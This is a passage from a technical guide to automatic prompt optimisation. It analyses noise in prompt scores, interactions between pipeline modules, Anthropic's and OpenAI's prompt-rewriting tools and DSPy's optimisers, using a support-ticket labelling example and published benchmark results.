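Here w is the average of pₙ(1 − pₙ) over the prompts, and s² is the variance of their true success rates.

Only the noise shrinks as M grows. Suppose 16 prompts have true rates that average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The real differences contribute 0.0025 to the variance. With one answer per prompt, the noise contributes about 0.23, nearly a hundred times as much. The two contributions become equal at about 90 answers per prompt.

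One would expect more questions to solve this, since averaging over many questions also reduces noise. But averaging can remove the real differences too. Let v be the average variance between prompts on a single question, c the average covariance between two questions (positive if prompts that help on one tend to help on the other, negative if they tend to hurt), and w the average of p(1 − p) over the questions as well as the prompts. For K questions with M answers each, and leaving aside the factor 1 − 1/N, the formula of Gao and colleagues then gives

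$$\frac{\text{real differences}}{\text{noise}} = \frac{M\,[\,v+(K-1)\,c\,]}{w}$$

If c is positive, each added question makes good prompts easier to recognise. If c is zero, added questions don't change the ratio, although each requires M more answers per prompt. If c is negative, they lower the ratio. When the total number of answers is fixed, adding questions leaves fewer answers to each, and the ratio falls unless prompts that help on one question help equally on all the others. A prompt that fixes cancellation tickets but breaks login tickets scores about the same as other prompts on a mixture of the two, so its score gives an optimiser no basis for choosing it.

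Gao and colleagues measured both terms for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from 2025, with 16 prompts and 128 answers per question. On IFBench, which checks whether answers obey exact constraints on format and wording, the differences between prompts were larger than the noise between answers. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the noise was larger, and the ratio of prompt differences to noise fell as they added problems. On IFBench the ratio stayed level, which they take as a sign that a good prompt helps on many questions. But by the formula above, a shared benefit would make the ratio rise, and a level ratio only means that c is near zero.

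They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to write better prompts, rewarding it for the scores its prompts earned. Training on all 64 IFBench training questions raised the score on new questions from 35.0% to 39.5%, compared with 39.1% for GEPA. With all 30 AIME problems, neither method improved on the baseline. Their remedy, p1, measures how much the prompts differ on every pair of training problems and trains on the pair with the largest real differences.

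| Prompt for Qwen3-4B | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0% | 54.4% |
| GEPA, 30 problems | 46.9% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, 30 problems | 47.2% | 54.6% |
| p1, best pair of problems | 54.0% | 62.2% |
| p1, another highly ranked pair | 50.1% | 57.2% |
| p1, one problem (two tries) | 47.8%, 45.0% | 55.2%, 51.3% |

The prompt trained on the best pair of problems also helped on two sets from another competition and improved a larger model of the same family. Training on a single problem raised the score on that problem but not on new ones, which is overfitting. On IFBench, smaller subsets did worse than the full set, with 16 questions giving 37.4% and one question 35.4%. So the advice to use fewer examples applies to tasks where different inputs work best with different prompts, and following it elsewhere throws away useful data.

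The gains from p1 deserve some caution. Results from two highly ranked pairs differ by 4 points on AIME 2025, so the gain depends a good deal on which problems the method picks. On the still smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair added only 1.4 points. The winning prompt told the model to write out its unedited thoughts, including dead ends and doubts. Models trained to reason at length, such as Qwen3-1.7B, already do that, which may be one reason it gained so little.

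The measurement behind p1 also needs far too many answers for a preliminary test, since running 16 prompts 128 times on each of 30 problems produces 61,440 answers. But the idea is useful at a small scale. If the 15 candidates for the ticket task all score within a couple of tickets of each other, their differences are probably noise, and an optimiser given the same tickets would be choosing among them almost at random. Running the same 20 tickets several times would average out the randomness of the answers, but the winner might still be the prompt that suits those particular tickets. The company should use its extra rollouts on new tickets first, because they guard against both problems.

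### Whether the modules of a pipeline need tuning together

If a system is a pipeline, the team also needs to find out whether its prompts interact. Suppose the company's first module labels a ticket and its second drafts a reply from the ticket and the labels. When each is tested alone, a new labelling prompt raises the score of the final reply by 6 points and a new reply prompt raises it by 4. If the prompts do not interact, using both raises the score by 10 points. Any other result is an interaction, which could happen if the new labelling prompt produces labels in a form that the new reply prompt mishandles.

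Interactions between modules affect how many settings a team has to score. If two modules don't interact and each has ten candidate prompts, a team can tune them separately and score about 20 settings. If they interact strongly, the team may have to search all 100 combinations. Tools that optimise a whole pipeline at once exist largely for that case.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on pipelines of two modules. They wrote ten prompts for each module and ran all 100 pairs on 30 questions, in six combinations of model and task, which makes 18,000 evaluations. Then they split the variation in scores by analysis of variance (ANOVA), a standard method of dividing variation among its causes. They first subtracted each question's average score, so that hard questions did not count as bad prompts. The remaining variation goes to the first module's prompt, the second module's prompt, the interaction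 and leftover noise. For n questions, the interaction part is

$$SS_{A\times B} = n\sum_{i,j}\left(\bar Y_{ij}-\bar Y_{i}-\bar Y_{j}+\bar Y\right)^2$$

Here Ȳᵢⱼ is the average score of prompt i in the first module with prompt j in the second, Ȳᵢ and Ȳⱼ are each prompt's average across all the prompts in the other module, and Ȳ is the overall average. The bracket is zero when the effects of the two prompts add up.

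Zhang and colleagues found that the interaction accounted for between 0.18% and 2.15% of the total variation, and it was never statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.52). Noise alone should produce almost exactly this range. The interaction has 81 degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which a 10 by 10 grid can depart from simple addition. Once the question averages are removed, the 3,000 scores in a grid have 2,970 degrees of freedom, so noise should give the interaction about 2.7% (81 out of 2,970) of the variation that question difficulty doesn't explain. Question difficulty explained between 19% and 91% of the total, so the interaction's expected share of the total is between about 0.25% and 2.2%.

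Their coupling test repeats this for a team's own pipeline, at a cost of about $80:

1. Write ten prompts for each of two modules.
2. Run all 100 pairs on the same 30 questions.
3. Subtract each question's average and test the interaction by analysis of variance.
4. If it is significant, tune the modules together. If not, tune them one at a time, and only those that pass the headroom test.

The later version of the paper puts the coupling question first. Most teams should probably begin instead with the $5 test on each module, because if no prompt for any module helps, there is little left to tune jointly. A pipeline of five modules also has ten pairs, and a separate grid for every pair would cost ten times as much as one grid. But testing modules separately would miss a gain that appears only when two modules change at once.

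The modules may interact even if the test result isn't significant. Suppose the interaction typically moves a pair's score by 1 point, up or down, while scores otherwise vary by 20 points. A test on a grid of 3,000 scores would detect the interaction only about 15% of the time. Yet the best-matched of the 100 pairs would gain about 2.5 points from it, more than the threshold of the headroom test.

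The six p-values are also oddly high, all above 0.52. If the modules were independent and the test well calibrated, each p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and all six would exceed 0.52 only about 1% of the time. A likely cause is that the test's noise estimate includes variation from prompts suiting some questions better than others. That makes the estimate too large, so the test is too likely to miss an interaction. The six grids make large interactions unlikely in the pipelines Zhang and colleagues tried, but small ones remain quite possible.

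Other papers have found signs of these interactions. *ADOPT* (2025), which presents an optimiser for pipelines, assumes that one step's best prompt may depend on the others, but that assumption isn't evidence. *MASPOB* (2026) reports that, in systems of several agents, tuning one agent at a time came close to an exhaustive search of all the combinations and cut the running time by at least 98%, which supports Zhang and colleagues. Updating connected agents in pairs did better still on HotpotQA and grade-school maths. In *MASPO* (2026), the ranking of an agent's candidate prompts overlapped by only 0.63 from one round of tuning to the next, as the other agents changed. Some of that shift must come from noisy scores, since rankings change when prompts are re-scored even if nothing else changes.

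The clearest interactions involve more than wording. *VIEWCRAFT* (2026) optimises both what an agent sees and the instructions for reading it. Searching for both together beat alternating between them by 1.3 points (confidence interval 0.6 to 2.1). In *Learning from Research* (2026), replacing a set of skills that scored 75.4% on its own with one that scored 73.7% raised the whole agent's score from 80.7% to 84.8%, although the gain is only about seven of 171 runs (57 tasks, three runs each).

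This suggests that the support company can run a smaller check than the full grid. If a new labelling prompt changes only how the model decides on labels, the company can tune the two modules separately with little risk. If it changes the form of the reply module's input, for example from a list of labels to a list with reasons, the company should re-run the reply module's best few prompts on the new input before choosing one.

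## Rewriting a prompt in one pass: the Anthropic and OpenAI tools

The headroom test needs a handful of candidate prompts, and the quickest way to get one is to have a model rewrite the prompt already in use. Anthropic released a tool for this, the prompt improver, in November 2024 as part of the Console, its website where developers try out Claude models. OpenAI introduced its prompt optimiser alongside GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic has since retired its tool and OpenAI has scheduled half of its own for shutdown, but anyone can still ask a model to rewrite a prompt.

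### Anthropic's four steps on a support ticket

The user pasted in a prompt. They could also describe what was wrong with the current outputs and supply sample inputs with ideal answers. According to Anthropic, the tool then did the following:

1. It found any examples in the prompt and extracted them.
2. It drafted a structured template with XML tags, which are paired markers around each part of a text.
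3. It added detailed instructions to reason step by step before answering.
4. It rewrote the examples so that they showed this reasoning.

It could also write a "prefill", the opening words of the reply, which the model then continues. When the reply already begins with the right tag, the model is unlikely to write an apology to the customer instead.

Suppose the support company starts from this prompt, where the double brackets mark the place for each new ticket:

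```
Label this support ticket as billing, login, bug, cancellation,
feature request or other.
Example: "You charged me twice this month and now I can't sign in
to see the invoice" is billing and login.
{{ticket}}
```

The four steps would produce something like this (the wording is invented):

```
<example>
<ticket>You charged me twice this month and now I can't sign in
to see the invoice</ticket>
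<analysis>The customer reports a double charge, which is billing.
The customer also cannot sign in, which is login.</analysis>
<answer>billing, login</answer>
</example>

Label the support ticket below. The labels are billing, login, bug,
cancellation, feature request and other.

<ticket>{{ticket}}</ticket>

First, inside <analysis> tags:
1. List each problem or request in the ticket.
2. Choose the label that fits each one.
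3. Remove any label that the ticket does not support.

Then write the labels inside <answer> tags, separated by commas.
```

The six labels, the sample ticket and its double label all come from the company. The rest is general advice that would suit almost any classification task, and the tool didn't run the new prompt on any test tickets to see whether the advice helped. Anthropic's *Improve a prompt* documents the version that other programs could call. A request contained the prompt, optional feedback and the name of the target model, with no place for test data or a metric. The reply contained one rewritten prompt and sometimes a prefill, but no score. The tool therefore counts as rewriting by rules and not as a search.

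One advantage of not searching is that the rewrite's first score on the validation tickets is a fair estimate, because nobody picked the rewrite for its score. If the company asks for ten rewrites and keeps the one that scores best, that score is no longer a fair estimate.

The new format can also break the company's metric and software. If the metric compares the whole reply with the staff's labels, every reply from the new prompt will fail, because each one now begins with an analysis. Both the metric and the software have to read only the text inside the answer tags.

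### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's announcement, *Improve your prompts in the developer console*, reports that its prompt improver "increased accuracy by 30%" on a classification test. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, had to match article titles to a sentence taken at random from one of 500 Wikipedia articles. Anthropic published neither the original prompt nor its score, and did not say whether the 30% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If the original prompt scored 40%, a 30% relative gain would raise the score to 52%, and a 30-point gain would raise it to 70%.

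The missing baseline also makes it hard to tell how much of the gain could be luck. With one question per article and a baseline of 40%, the smaller relative gain of 30% would be 12 points, or nearly four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. With a baseline of 10%, the same relative gain would be only 3 points, or about one and a half standard errors, which could be chance.

In the other test, the improved prompt kept the summaries of all ten Wikipedia articles within a set word range. Anthropic says the tool brought adherence "up to 100%" but doesn't give the starting rate. Ten out of ten is also weak evidence by itself, since a prompt that keeps to the range only three times in four would get the same result about 6% of the time. Anthropic reported no repeat runs, no other tasks and no comparison with a simpler change, such as adding one line that asks for step-by-step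 reasoning.

The announcement also quotes a customer, Kapa.ai, which used the improver to move several workflows to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and said it got to production faster. Saving developers' time may be the better reason to use such a tool, and that benefit doesn't depend on the accuracy figures.

### Longer and slower answers

Anthropic recommended the improver for complex tasks that need detailed reasoning, for work where accuracy matters more than speed, and for prompts whose outputs need a lot of improvement. Where cost or delay matters, Anthropic suggested simpler prompts, because the improver's templates lead to longer and slower replies. If the reasoning was too long, users could add an instruction about its length.

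Labelling the tickets with the new prompt costs only a little more. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-priced model from June 2026, at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. If the new prompt is 200 tokens longer and each reply 100 tokens longer, 10,000 tickets cost about $14 more. The delay matters more if a customer is waiting for the reply. If the short prompt was already labelling tickets correctly, the company gains nothing from the extra money and time.

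### What remains of Anthropic's tool

On 17 July 2026 Anthropic announced that the old Workbench, the part of the Console that contained the improver, would close on 17 August. The three experimental services that let other programs generate prompts, improve them and turn them into templates would close with it, and requests to them would return errors. On 18 August Anthropic renamed the updated Workbench "playground". Anthropic's help page, *How do I use the playground?*, confirms that Workbench is retired and says that the playground cannot save prompt history or evaluate prompts. It does not list automatic prompt improvement among the playground's features. A third-party newsletter, Claude Marketplaces' *This week in Claude* (2026), reported on 24 August that the three services were returning errors and that users who had not exported their saved prompts had lost them.

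The newsletter also points out that a "meta-prompt", an ordinary request asking a model for a better prompt, can replace each service. The support company could give a current model its prompt, five tickets that the prompt got wrong, the labels staff chose for them and the name of the model that will do the labelling. It should ask for a list of the changes along with the new prompt, so that somebody can strike out any rule the company never made. A reasonable place to start is the prompt behind Anthropic's prompt generator, a companion tool that wrote first drafts. In July 2026 Anthropic was still linking to a notebook that shows it.

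A team that copies the four steps should leave out the prefill, at least for the newest models. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returns an error for any request that contains one, so a prompt that came with a prefill in 2024 would now fail on every ticket. Developers can instead use "structured outputs", a setting that makes the model return data in a fixed format they define.

Adding reasoning steps to a prompt still works but is less useful than it was. Claude Fable 5 always thinks before answering, and this can't be turned off. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 think by default. If the prompt also asks for a written analysis, the company pays for two rounds of reasoning. In July 2026 Anthropic still described the improver as compatible with all Claude models, including those that think, but both of its published tests predate those models. Anthropic's current advice in *Prompting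 best practices* is narrower, recommending numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. OpenAI warns in a guide to GPT-5.5, quoted by gu-log (2026), that old prompts often over-specify the process.

By that standard, the first step in the ticket prompt, "List each problem or request", is worth keeping because it specifies that every problem counts, which is how this company's staff label tickets. A thinking model would probably remove unsupported labels even without the instruction "Remove any label that the ticket does not support".

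### OpenAI's prompt optimiser

OpenAI's tool has two modes. In the simpler one, which OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* describes as a chat interface, the user enters a prompt and gets back a version that follows OpenAI's current advice. OpenAI's tutorial *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement Using the New Optimizer* (2025) lists the faults the tool removes: contradictory instructions, missing or unclear output formats, and examples that conflict with the instructions. If the ticket prompt said "return one label" above an example with two, the optimiser should catch the conflict. The tool explains each change in a comment, and the user can ask for further edits.

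The other mode works from graded outputs. The user loads a dataset with at least three rows, each containing a response from the current prompt and at least one grade from a person or an automatic grader. The optimiser uses the grades and any written critiques to rewrite the prompt. The user then generates new outputs, grades them and repeats the process. In this mode, the optimiser can pick up task requirements that general rules don't cover. For example, if staff mark a reply as bad and write "this customer also can't sign in", the optimiser can find the double-label rule.

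Three rows are enough to start the tool but far too few to judge its work, since a prompt that is right on half of all tickets gets all three right one time in eight. OpenAI does not describe any step in which the tool scores the new prompt against the old one. It says that the optimiser "generally provides a strict improvement" but that the new prompt may do worse on specific inputs, and it tells users to evaluate and read the new prompt before using it.

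### OpenAI's two tests with GPT-5

The August 2025 tutorial gives before-and-after results for the chat mode on two tasks.

| Task and measure | Original prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-5: scripts with exactly the right answer | 100% | 100% |
| Coding: average running time | 7.9 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| Coding: average peak memory | 3,626 KB | 578 KB |
| Coding: a model judge's rating for following the task, out of 5 | 4.40 | 4.90 |
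| Coding: a model judge's rating for code quality, out of 5 | 4.73 | 4.90 |
| Financial questions, GPT-5-mini: robustness | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Financial questions, GPT-5-mini: grounding in the documents | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the coding task, GPT-5 wrote programs to find the most frequent words in a long text, and OpenAI generated 30 programs with each prompt. OpenAI had planted contradictions in the original prompt, such as asking for exact results while allowing approximate methods, and predicted that they would cause subtle errors. But all 30 programs from the original prompt gave the right answer. One likely reason is that the same second message accompanied both prompts and specified how to split the text into words and break ties.

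The large memory saving is weak evidence about the optimiser, because the optimised prompt contains a complete working program for this exact task, written with the memory-saving method, and GPT-5 only had to copy it. A team that already has a good solution doesn't need thirty more, and most tasks have no single answer that could go into the prompt. The judge's ratings are also weak evidence, because the judge was GPT-5 rating code that GPT-5 had written.

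The financial test, from the FailSafeQA benchmark, is closer to real use. Its questions can have misspellings or missing words, and its documents can have scanning errors or irrelevant text. A good system answers when the document supports an answer and declines otherwise. OpenAI's original prompt was three sentences long, and the optimised one was about a page, with an order of priorities, rules for refusing and a fixed output format.

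The gains in the table are in the share of answers that scored a perfect 6. OpenAI says it counted only these because GPT-5-mini scored at least 4 almost every time even with the original prompt. A more lenient standard would therefore have left little room for improvement. The tutorial doesn't give the number of test questions. Its published code runs a single question by default, and the four summary figures are typed in by hand. If the test had 50 questions, the gain in robustness would be a little over two standard errors.

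The optimised prompt also fits the benchmark suspiciously well. It warns of "misspellings, missing words, or non-financial phrasing", which are the three ways FailSafeQA corrupts its questions. It also warns of scanning errors, missing documents and irrelevant documents. The original prompt mentioned only missing and irrelevant documents. OpenAI says it ran the optimiser once with no further instructions, and doesn't explain where the other warnings came from. The model behind the optimiser may have guessed well or may have known the benchmark. A company with private data and its own unusual failures should expect less from a single run.

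### The end of the dataset mode

The dataset mode belongs to Evals, OpenAI's platform for testing prompts and models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June 2026 that existing tests would become read-only on 31 October and the whole platform would shut down on 30 November. An update to OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (2025) also says that Evals will be unavailable from 30 November, and OpenAI's *Changelog* lists no postponement up to 5 November. Confirmation that the shutdown happened that day is harder to find. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026), published on 1 December, still describes it as scheduled, but teams should assume that the dataset mode is gone.

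The notice does not cover the chat mode. But "prompt objects", the saved prompts in which the 2025 tutorial stored its results, were due to end on the same day as Evals, and OpenAI tells users to move the text into their own code. It recommends moving the tests to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. It also plans to withdraw the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 11 December 2026. After that, developers can repeat the tutorial's two tests on the original models only if OpenAI provides dedicated capacity, which it says may be possible in some cases.

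## Searching over instructions and examples with DSPy

Unlike the Anthropic and OpenAI tools, DSPy can score the prompts it tries on the user's own examples. It is a free Python library that began at Stanford, and its open-source licence lets a team keep using any version it has installed. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, compared writing prompts by trial and error to setting a classifier's weights by hand. In DSPy, the developer instead declares what goes into each model call and what should come out, and an optimiser fills in the rest of the prompt.

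### Signatures and modules

DSPy calls a declaration of inputs and outputs a signature. The support company's two-module pipeline, which labels a ticket and then drafts a reply, could look like this:

```python
class LabelTicket(dspy.Signature):
    """Label this support ticket."""
    ticket: str = dspy.InputField()
    labels: list[Literal["billing", "login", "bug", "cancellation",
                         "feature request", "other"]] = dspy.OutputField()

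class SupportDesk(dspy.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        self.label = dspy.Predict(LabelTicket)
        self.reply = dspy.ChainOfThought("ticket, labels: list[str] -> reply")

    def forward(self, ticket):
        labels = self.label(ticket=ticket).labels
        return self.reply(ticket=ticket, labels=labels)
```

The first signature has an instruction, one input and an output limited to the six labels. The second is a shorthand with no instruction, so DSPy makes one from the field names. In an example from Khattab and colleagues, `english_document -> french_translation` is enough to get a translation. `Predict` makes a plain model call. `ChainOfThought` adds a field for the model's reasoning before its answer, so a developer can test step-by-step reasoning by replacing `Predict` with `ChainOfThought`.

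When the program runs, DSPy writes a prompt from each signature, sends it to the model and reads the reply back into the declared fields. An optimiser can change two things in that prompt, the instruction and the list of demonstrations, which starts empty. It returns a changed copy of the program and leaves the original as it was. The company can save the copy as a text file and read what the optimiser put into it.

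The current release is 3.5.0, according to DSPy's package page. pepy.tech's *dspy-ai*, a page of download statistics, dates it to 10 November 2026 and lists 3.1.3 as the most downloaded version of the past quarter. DSPy's selection guide covers about a dozen optimisers, of which these are the main ones:

| What it changes | Optimiser | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | LabeledFewShot | Inserts random labelled examples, with no model calls |
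| Demonstrations | BootstrapFewShot | Inserts examples that the program itself got right |
| Demonstrations | BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch | Builds many such sets and keeps the best |
| Demonstrations | KNNFewShot | Chooses the most similar training examples for each new input |
| Instructions | COPRO | Writes ten instructions per module, keeps the best and repeats |
| Instructions | GEPA | Rewrites instructions from written feedback |
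| Both | MIPROv2 | Searches combinations of instructions and demonstration sets |
| Both | SIMBA | Adds a rule or a demonstration aimed at the worst results in a small batch |
| Both | InferRules | Bootstraps demonstrations, then has a model turn them into written rules |
| Weights | BootstrapFinetune | Trains the model on examples that the program got right |

The guide suggests LabeledFewShot as a baseline. If a few random labelled tickets already bring the score up to the company's target, the company doesn't need a more expensive optimiser.

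### Bootstrapping demonstrations

Many of these optimisers rely on bootstrapping, in which a program's own successful runs become the examples in its prompts. On the company's 40 training tickets, BootstrapFewShot would do the following:

1. It copies the program and gives the copy, the "teacher", some labelled tickets as demonstrations.
2. It runs the teacher on a training ticket, after removing that ticket from the teacher's demonstrations so that the teacher cannot copy the answer.
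3. It scores the result with the metric. If the result passes, it keeps the trace, which records the inputs and outputs of every module.
4. It moves on to other tickets until it has enough passing traces, by default four, and puts them into the prompts. Labelled tickets straight from the training set fill the remaining places, up to 16 in all.

If the teacher gets half the tickets right, it will need about eight runs to collect four passing traces. The method is most useful in pipelines. The company has the staff's labels, but nobody has written out the reasoning behind a good reply. A passing trace provides an example of that reasoning.

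A passing trace can also contain a mistake. If the metric grades only the final reply, a ticket with the wrong label can still get an acceptable reply, and the wrong label then becomes a demonstration for the labelling module. DSPy passes the trace to the metric along with the answer, so the metric can check the labels too. The demonstrations also skew towards easy inputs, because a ticket that the teacher never gets right can't supply a trace. The usual remedy is a stronger teacher model.

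Luck partly determines which traces pass first, so BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch builds several demonstration sets, scores each on the validation set and keeps the best. Its candidates always include the program with no demonstrations, so the search can return the original prompt.

### What bootstrapping achieved in 2023

Khattab and colleagues tested bootstrapping on models that few teams would choose today, so the results are of mainly historical interest. On the maths problems of GSM8K, they used 200 for training and 300 for development. With GPT-3.5, the development scores rose as they added one technique after another:

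| Program for GPT-3.5 | Development score |
|---|---|
| Answers directly, no demonstrations | 24.0% |
| Reasons first, no demonstrations | 50.0% |
| Reasons first, eight random labelled examples | 63.0% |
| Reasons first, examples with reasoning written by people | 78.6% |
| Reasons first, bootstrapped demonstrations | 80.3% |
| The same, combining the answers of several such programs | 88.3% |

On about 1,300 test problems, bootstrapped demonstrations scored 72.9% and human-written reasoning scored 72.4%. The difference is too small to show which is better, but bootstrapping needed only the final answers, so people didn't have to write out the reasoning.

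The paper's headline claim is that GPT-3.5 rises from 33% to 82% on this task. The 33% is a development score for a program that answers directly with random examples, and the 82% is a test score for the combined programs. The two results therefore differ in the reasoning step and the combining of answers as well as the optimiser, and combining answers makes every later answer cost more.

In one case, bootstrapping led a program to reason even though it was written to answer directly. Its score rose from 24.0% to 44.0%, and to 64.7% when Khattab and colleagues used the improved program as the teacher for a second round. The metric checked only the last number in the answer, so the model could reason inside the answer field. Traces that contained this reasoning passed, and using them as demonstrations taught the model to reason every time.

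The gains on HotpotQA were smaller. For a program that searches Wikipedia twice before answering, bootstrapping raised exact-match accuracy on the test questions from 31.2% to 39.6% with GPT-3.5, and from 31.3% to 36.4% with Llama 2 13B. For an agent that decides when to search, one round of bootstrapping scored 31.0% on the development questions, below the 33.0% for demonstrations with human-written reasoning. A second round raised the score to 39.0%.

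### How MIPROv2 searches

Khattab and colleagues concentrated on demonstrations and left the instructions largely unchanged. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO to tune both. MIPROv2, the version now in DSPy, works in three steps.

MIPROv2 runs the program on training examples and builds several alternative sets of demonstrations for each module. By default, each set has up to four bootstrapped examples and up to four plain labelled ones.

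**Propose instructions.** A model writes several instructions for each module. The request to the model contains summaries of the training data and the program's code, some bootstrapped examples, and a randomly chosen tip such as "be concise" or "give the model a persona". Separate model calls write the summaries. For the tickets, the data summary might mention that many customers describe two problems at once. Nobody reads the summaries before they go into the request, and one that Opsahl-Ong and colleagues print ends with the questions "Is this correct? Can I improve this?"

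In each trial, MIPROv2 picks one instruction and one demonstration set for every module and scores the resulting program on a minibatch, a random sample of 35 validation examples by default. Every five trials, it takes the combination with the best average minibatch score so far and scores it on the whole validation set. At the end, it returns the combination that scored best on the whole set.

A surrogate model, which is a cheap statistical model of how choices affect scores, decides what to try next. MIPRO uses a method called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It divides past trials into a high-scoring group and the rest, and it favours combinations v with a high value of

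$$\frac{\ell(v)}{g(v)}$$

where ℓ(v) is the estimated probability of v among the high-scoring trials and g(v) is its probability among the others. Suppose that after 20 trials, instruction 3 has appeared in three of the best five and in two of the other 15. Its ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.13, or about 4.5, so the search will use it more often. The estimator also gives some weight to every option, so that an option with no early success can still come up again.

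A single score on 35 examples is too noisy to show much. The surrogate works because it pools scores across trials. An instruction used in ten trials has been tested on 350 examples, although with different demonstrations.

The company's 30 validation tickets are too few to fill the default minibatch. If the company sets the size of the search by hand, it must use a smaller minibatch or turn minibatches off to avoid an error from DSPy.

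### The size of the search

Suppose each of the company's two modules has 10 candidate instructions and 10 demonstration sets. Each module then has 10 × 10 = 100 possible prompts, and the pipeline has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible combinations. A third module of the same size would raise that to a million. On the "heavy" setting that Singhal and colleagues used, with 18 instructions and 18 demonstration sets per module, two modules would have nearly 105,000 combinations.

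Scoring all 10,000 combinations on 100 validation examples would take a million rollouts. A run of 40 trials takes 1,400 rollouts for the minibatches and about 800 for eight full evaluations, but it tries only 0.4% of the combinations. That can be enough if the effects of the choices roughly add up, because the search then only has to compare 40 options (two sets of instructions and two of demonstrations, with ten in each). Each option would come up about four times in 40 trials. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used a similar rule of thumb, keeping the number of candidates below the number of trials divided by the number of choices per trial. Zhang and colleagues measured small interactions between modules, which suggests that the effects often do nearly add up.

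An older DSPy guide says a simple optimisation run costs about $2 and takes ten minutes, but the current selection guide warns that a single run of MIPROv2 or GEPA can cost hundreds of dollars. The cost depends mainly on the model, the length of the prompts and the number of validation examples. Adding demonstrations to the prompt also makes every later call longer and more expensive.

MIPROv2 writes all its instructions before the search starts, so if none of them mentions double labels, running more trials won't produce one that does. GEPA writes new instructions during the search.

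### Instructions against demonstrations in 2024

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the instructions. Most tasks had 500 training examples, and the largest budget was equivalent to 50 full passes over them, or about 25,000 rollouts. The table gives average test scores over five runs.

| Task | No optimisation | Instructions only | Demonstrations only | Both (MIPRO) |
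|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoNe: logic puzzles with negation | 69.1 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | 36.1 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| HoVer: finding evidence for claims | 25.3 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| HotpotQA with formatting rules | 6.0 | 14.6 | 10.4 | 23.3 |
| Iris: naming a flower's species | 40.9 | 36.4 | 94.1 | 88.6 |
| Iris with a misspelt prompt | 32.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 68.7 |
| Heart disease: yes or no | 26.8 | 25.8 | 79.2 | 74.2 |

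Demonstrations alone beat instructions alone on six of the seven tasks. The difference was largest on heart disease and on the correctly spelt Iris task, where the starting instruction gave no criteria for the decision. The instruction writer did not infer the criteria from the data, but a few solved examples conveyed them well enough.

The heart-disease baseline of 26.8% is suspiciously low, though, because random guessing on a yes-or-no question scores about 50%. Either the model was systematically wrong or the metric rejected many of its answers. Some of the gain of more than 50 points probably came from getting the model to answer in a usable form. The Iris test set has only 75 flowers, and MIPRO classified about four fewer of them correctly than demonstrations did.

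Instructions mattered more on the version of HotpotQA with formatting rules. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues designed this task so that a few examples could not convey all the rules. The answer had to be in lower case if it was a person, without punctuation if it was a place, followed by "Peace!" if it was a date, and in capitals otherwise. Four examples might not include a date, for instance. The starting instruction already stated these rules, but the model still scored only 6%, so the optimiser's contribution was to state known rules more effectively. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues say that their optimisers could not infer a full set of rules from data. The support company's starting instruction should therefore include the rule to add "login" whenever a customer cannot sign in. Demonstrations can teach the model how the output should look.

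The surrogate model seems to have contributed little. When Opsahl-Ong and colleagues used it to choose demonstrations, it beat random search by 2.0 points on ScoNe and by 0.4 on both HotpotQA and HoVer, and only the ScoNe difference was statistically significant. Giving the model that writes the instructions information about the data and the program raised the score on HoVer from 25.7 to 32.5 but lowered it on ScoNe from 76.1 to 73.5.

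DSPy's current guide advises teams with small or skewed data to prefer instructions to demonstrations, which tend to overfit the training set. The 2024 results neither confirm nor refute this. On HotpotQA and HoVer, scores fell about as much from training to test with tuned demonstrations as with tuned instructions. But the test questions came from the same source as the training questions, so the experiment didn't test inputs that differ from the training data.

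### Tests on newer models and practical tasks

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran DSPy on six models from 2024 and 2025 and seven benchmarks, four of them medical. The average score was 61.4% with a plain DSPy prompt and 66.2% after switching from `Predict` to `ChainOfThought`. Random search over demonstrations and MIPROv2 raised it only to 66.3%. Several of the researchers helped to build DSPy, but a bias in favour of its optimisers is unlikely to explain so small a gain. However, the searches were short, with 16 trials for random search, 13 for MIPROv2, and at most three demonstrations.

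Even the benefit of `ChainOfThought` depended on the model. On o3-mini, which reasons before answering anyway, the average was 73.2% with the plain prompt, 72.7% with the added reasoning field and 73.1% with MIPROv2. Most leading models now reason by default, so DSPy will probably help them less than the 2023 results suggest. In the worst case, MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, from 68.5% to 56.5%. It had only 35 training and 35 validation examples for that benchmark, far below the 200 that DSPy's developers recommend. On IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, MIPROv2 raised Qwen3 4B's score from 75.3% with added reasoning to 78.8%.

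Benchmarks like these resemble exams more than office work. *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (Lemos, Alves and Ferraz, 2025) tests DSPy on five tasks chosen to reflect a company's production systems, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table compares each starting prompt with DSPy's optimised version.

| Task | Test examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attempts to get round a model's safety rules | 50 | 82.9% | 93.2% |
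| Spotting faulty data-analysis code, detailed prompt | Not stated | 64.0% | 82.0% |
| Spotting faulty data-analysis code, one-line prompt | Not stated | 37.3% | 74.0% |
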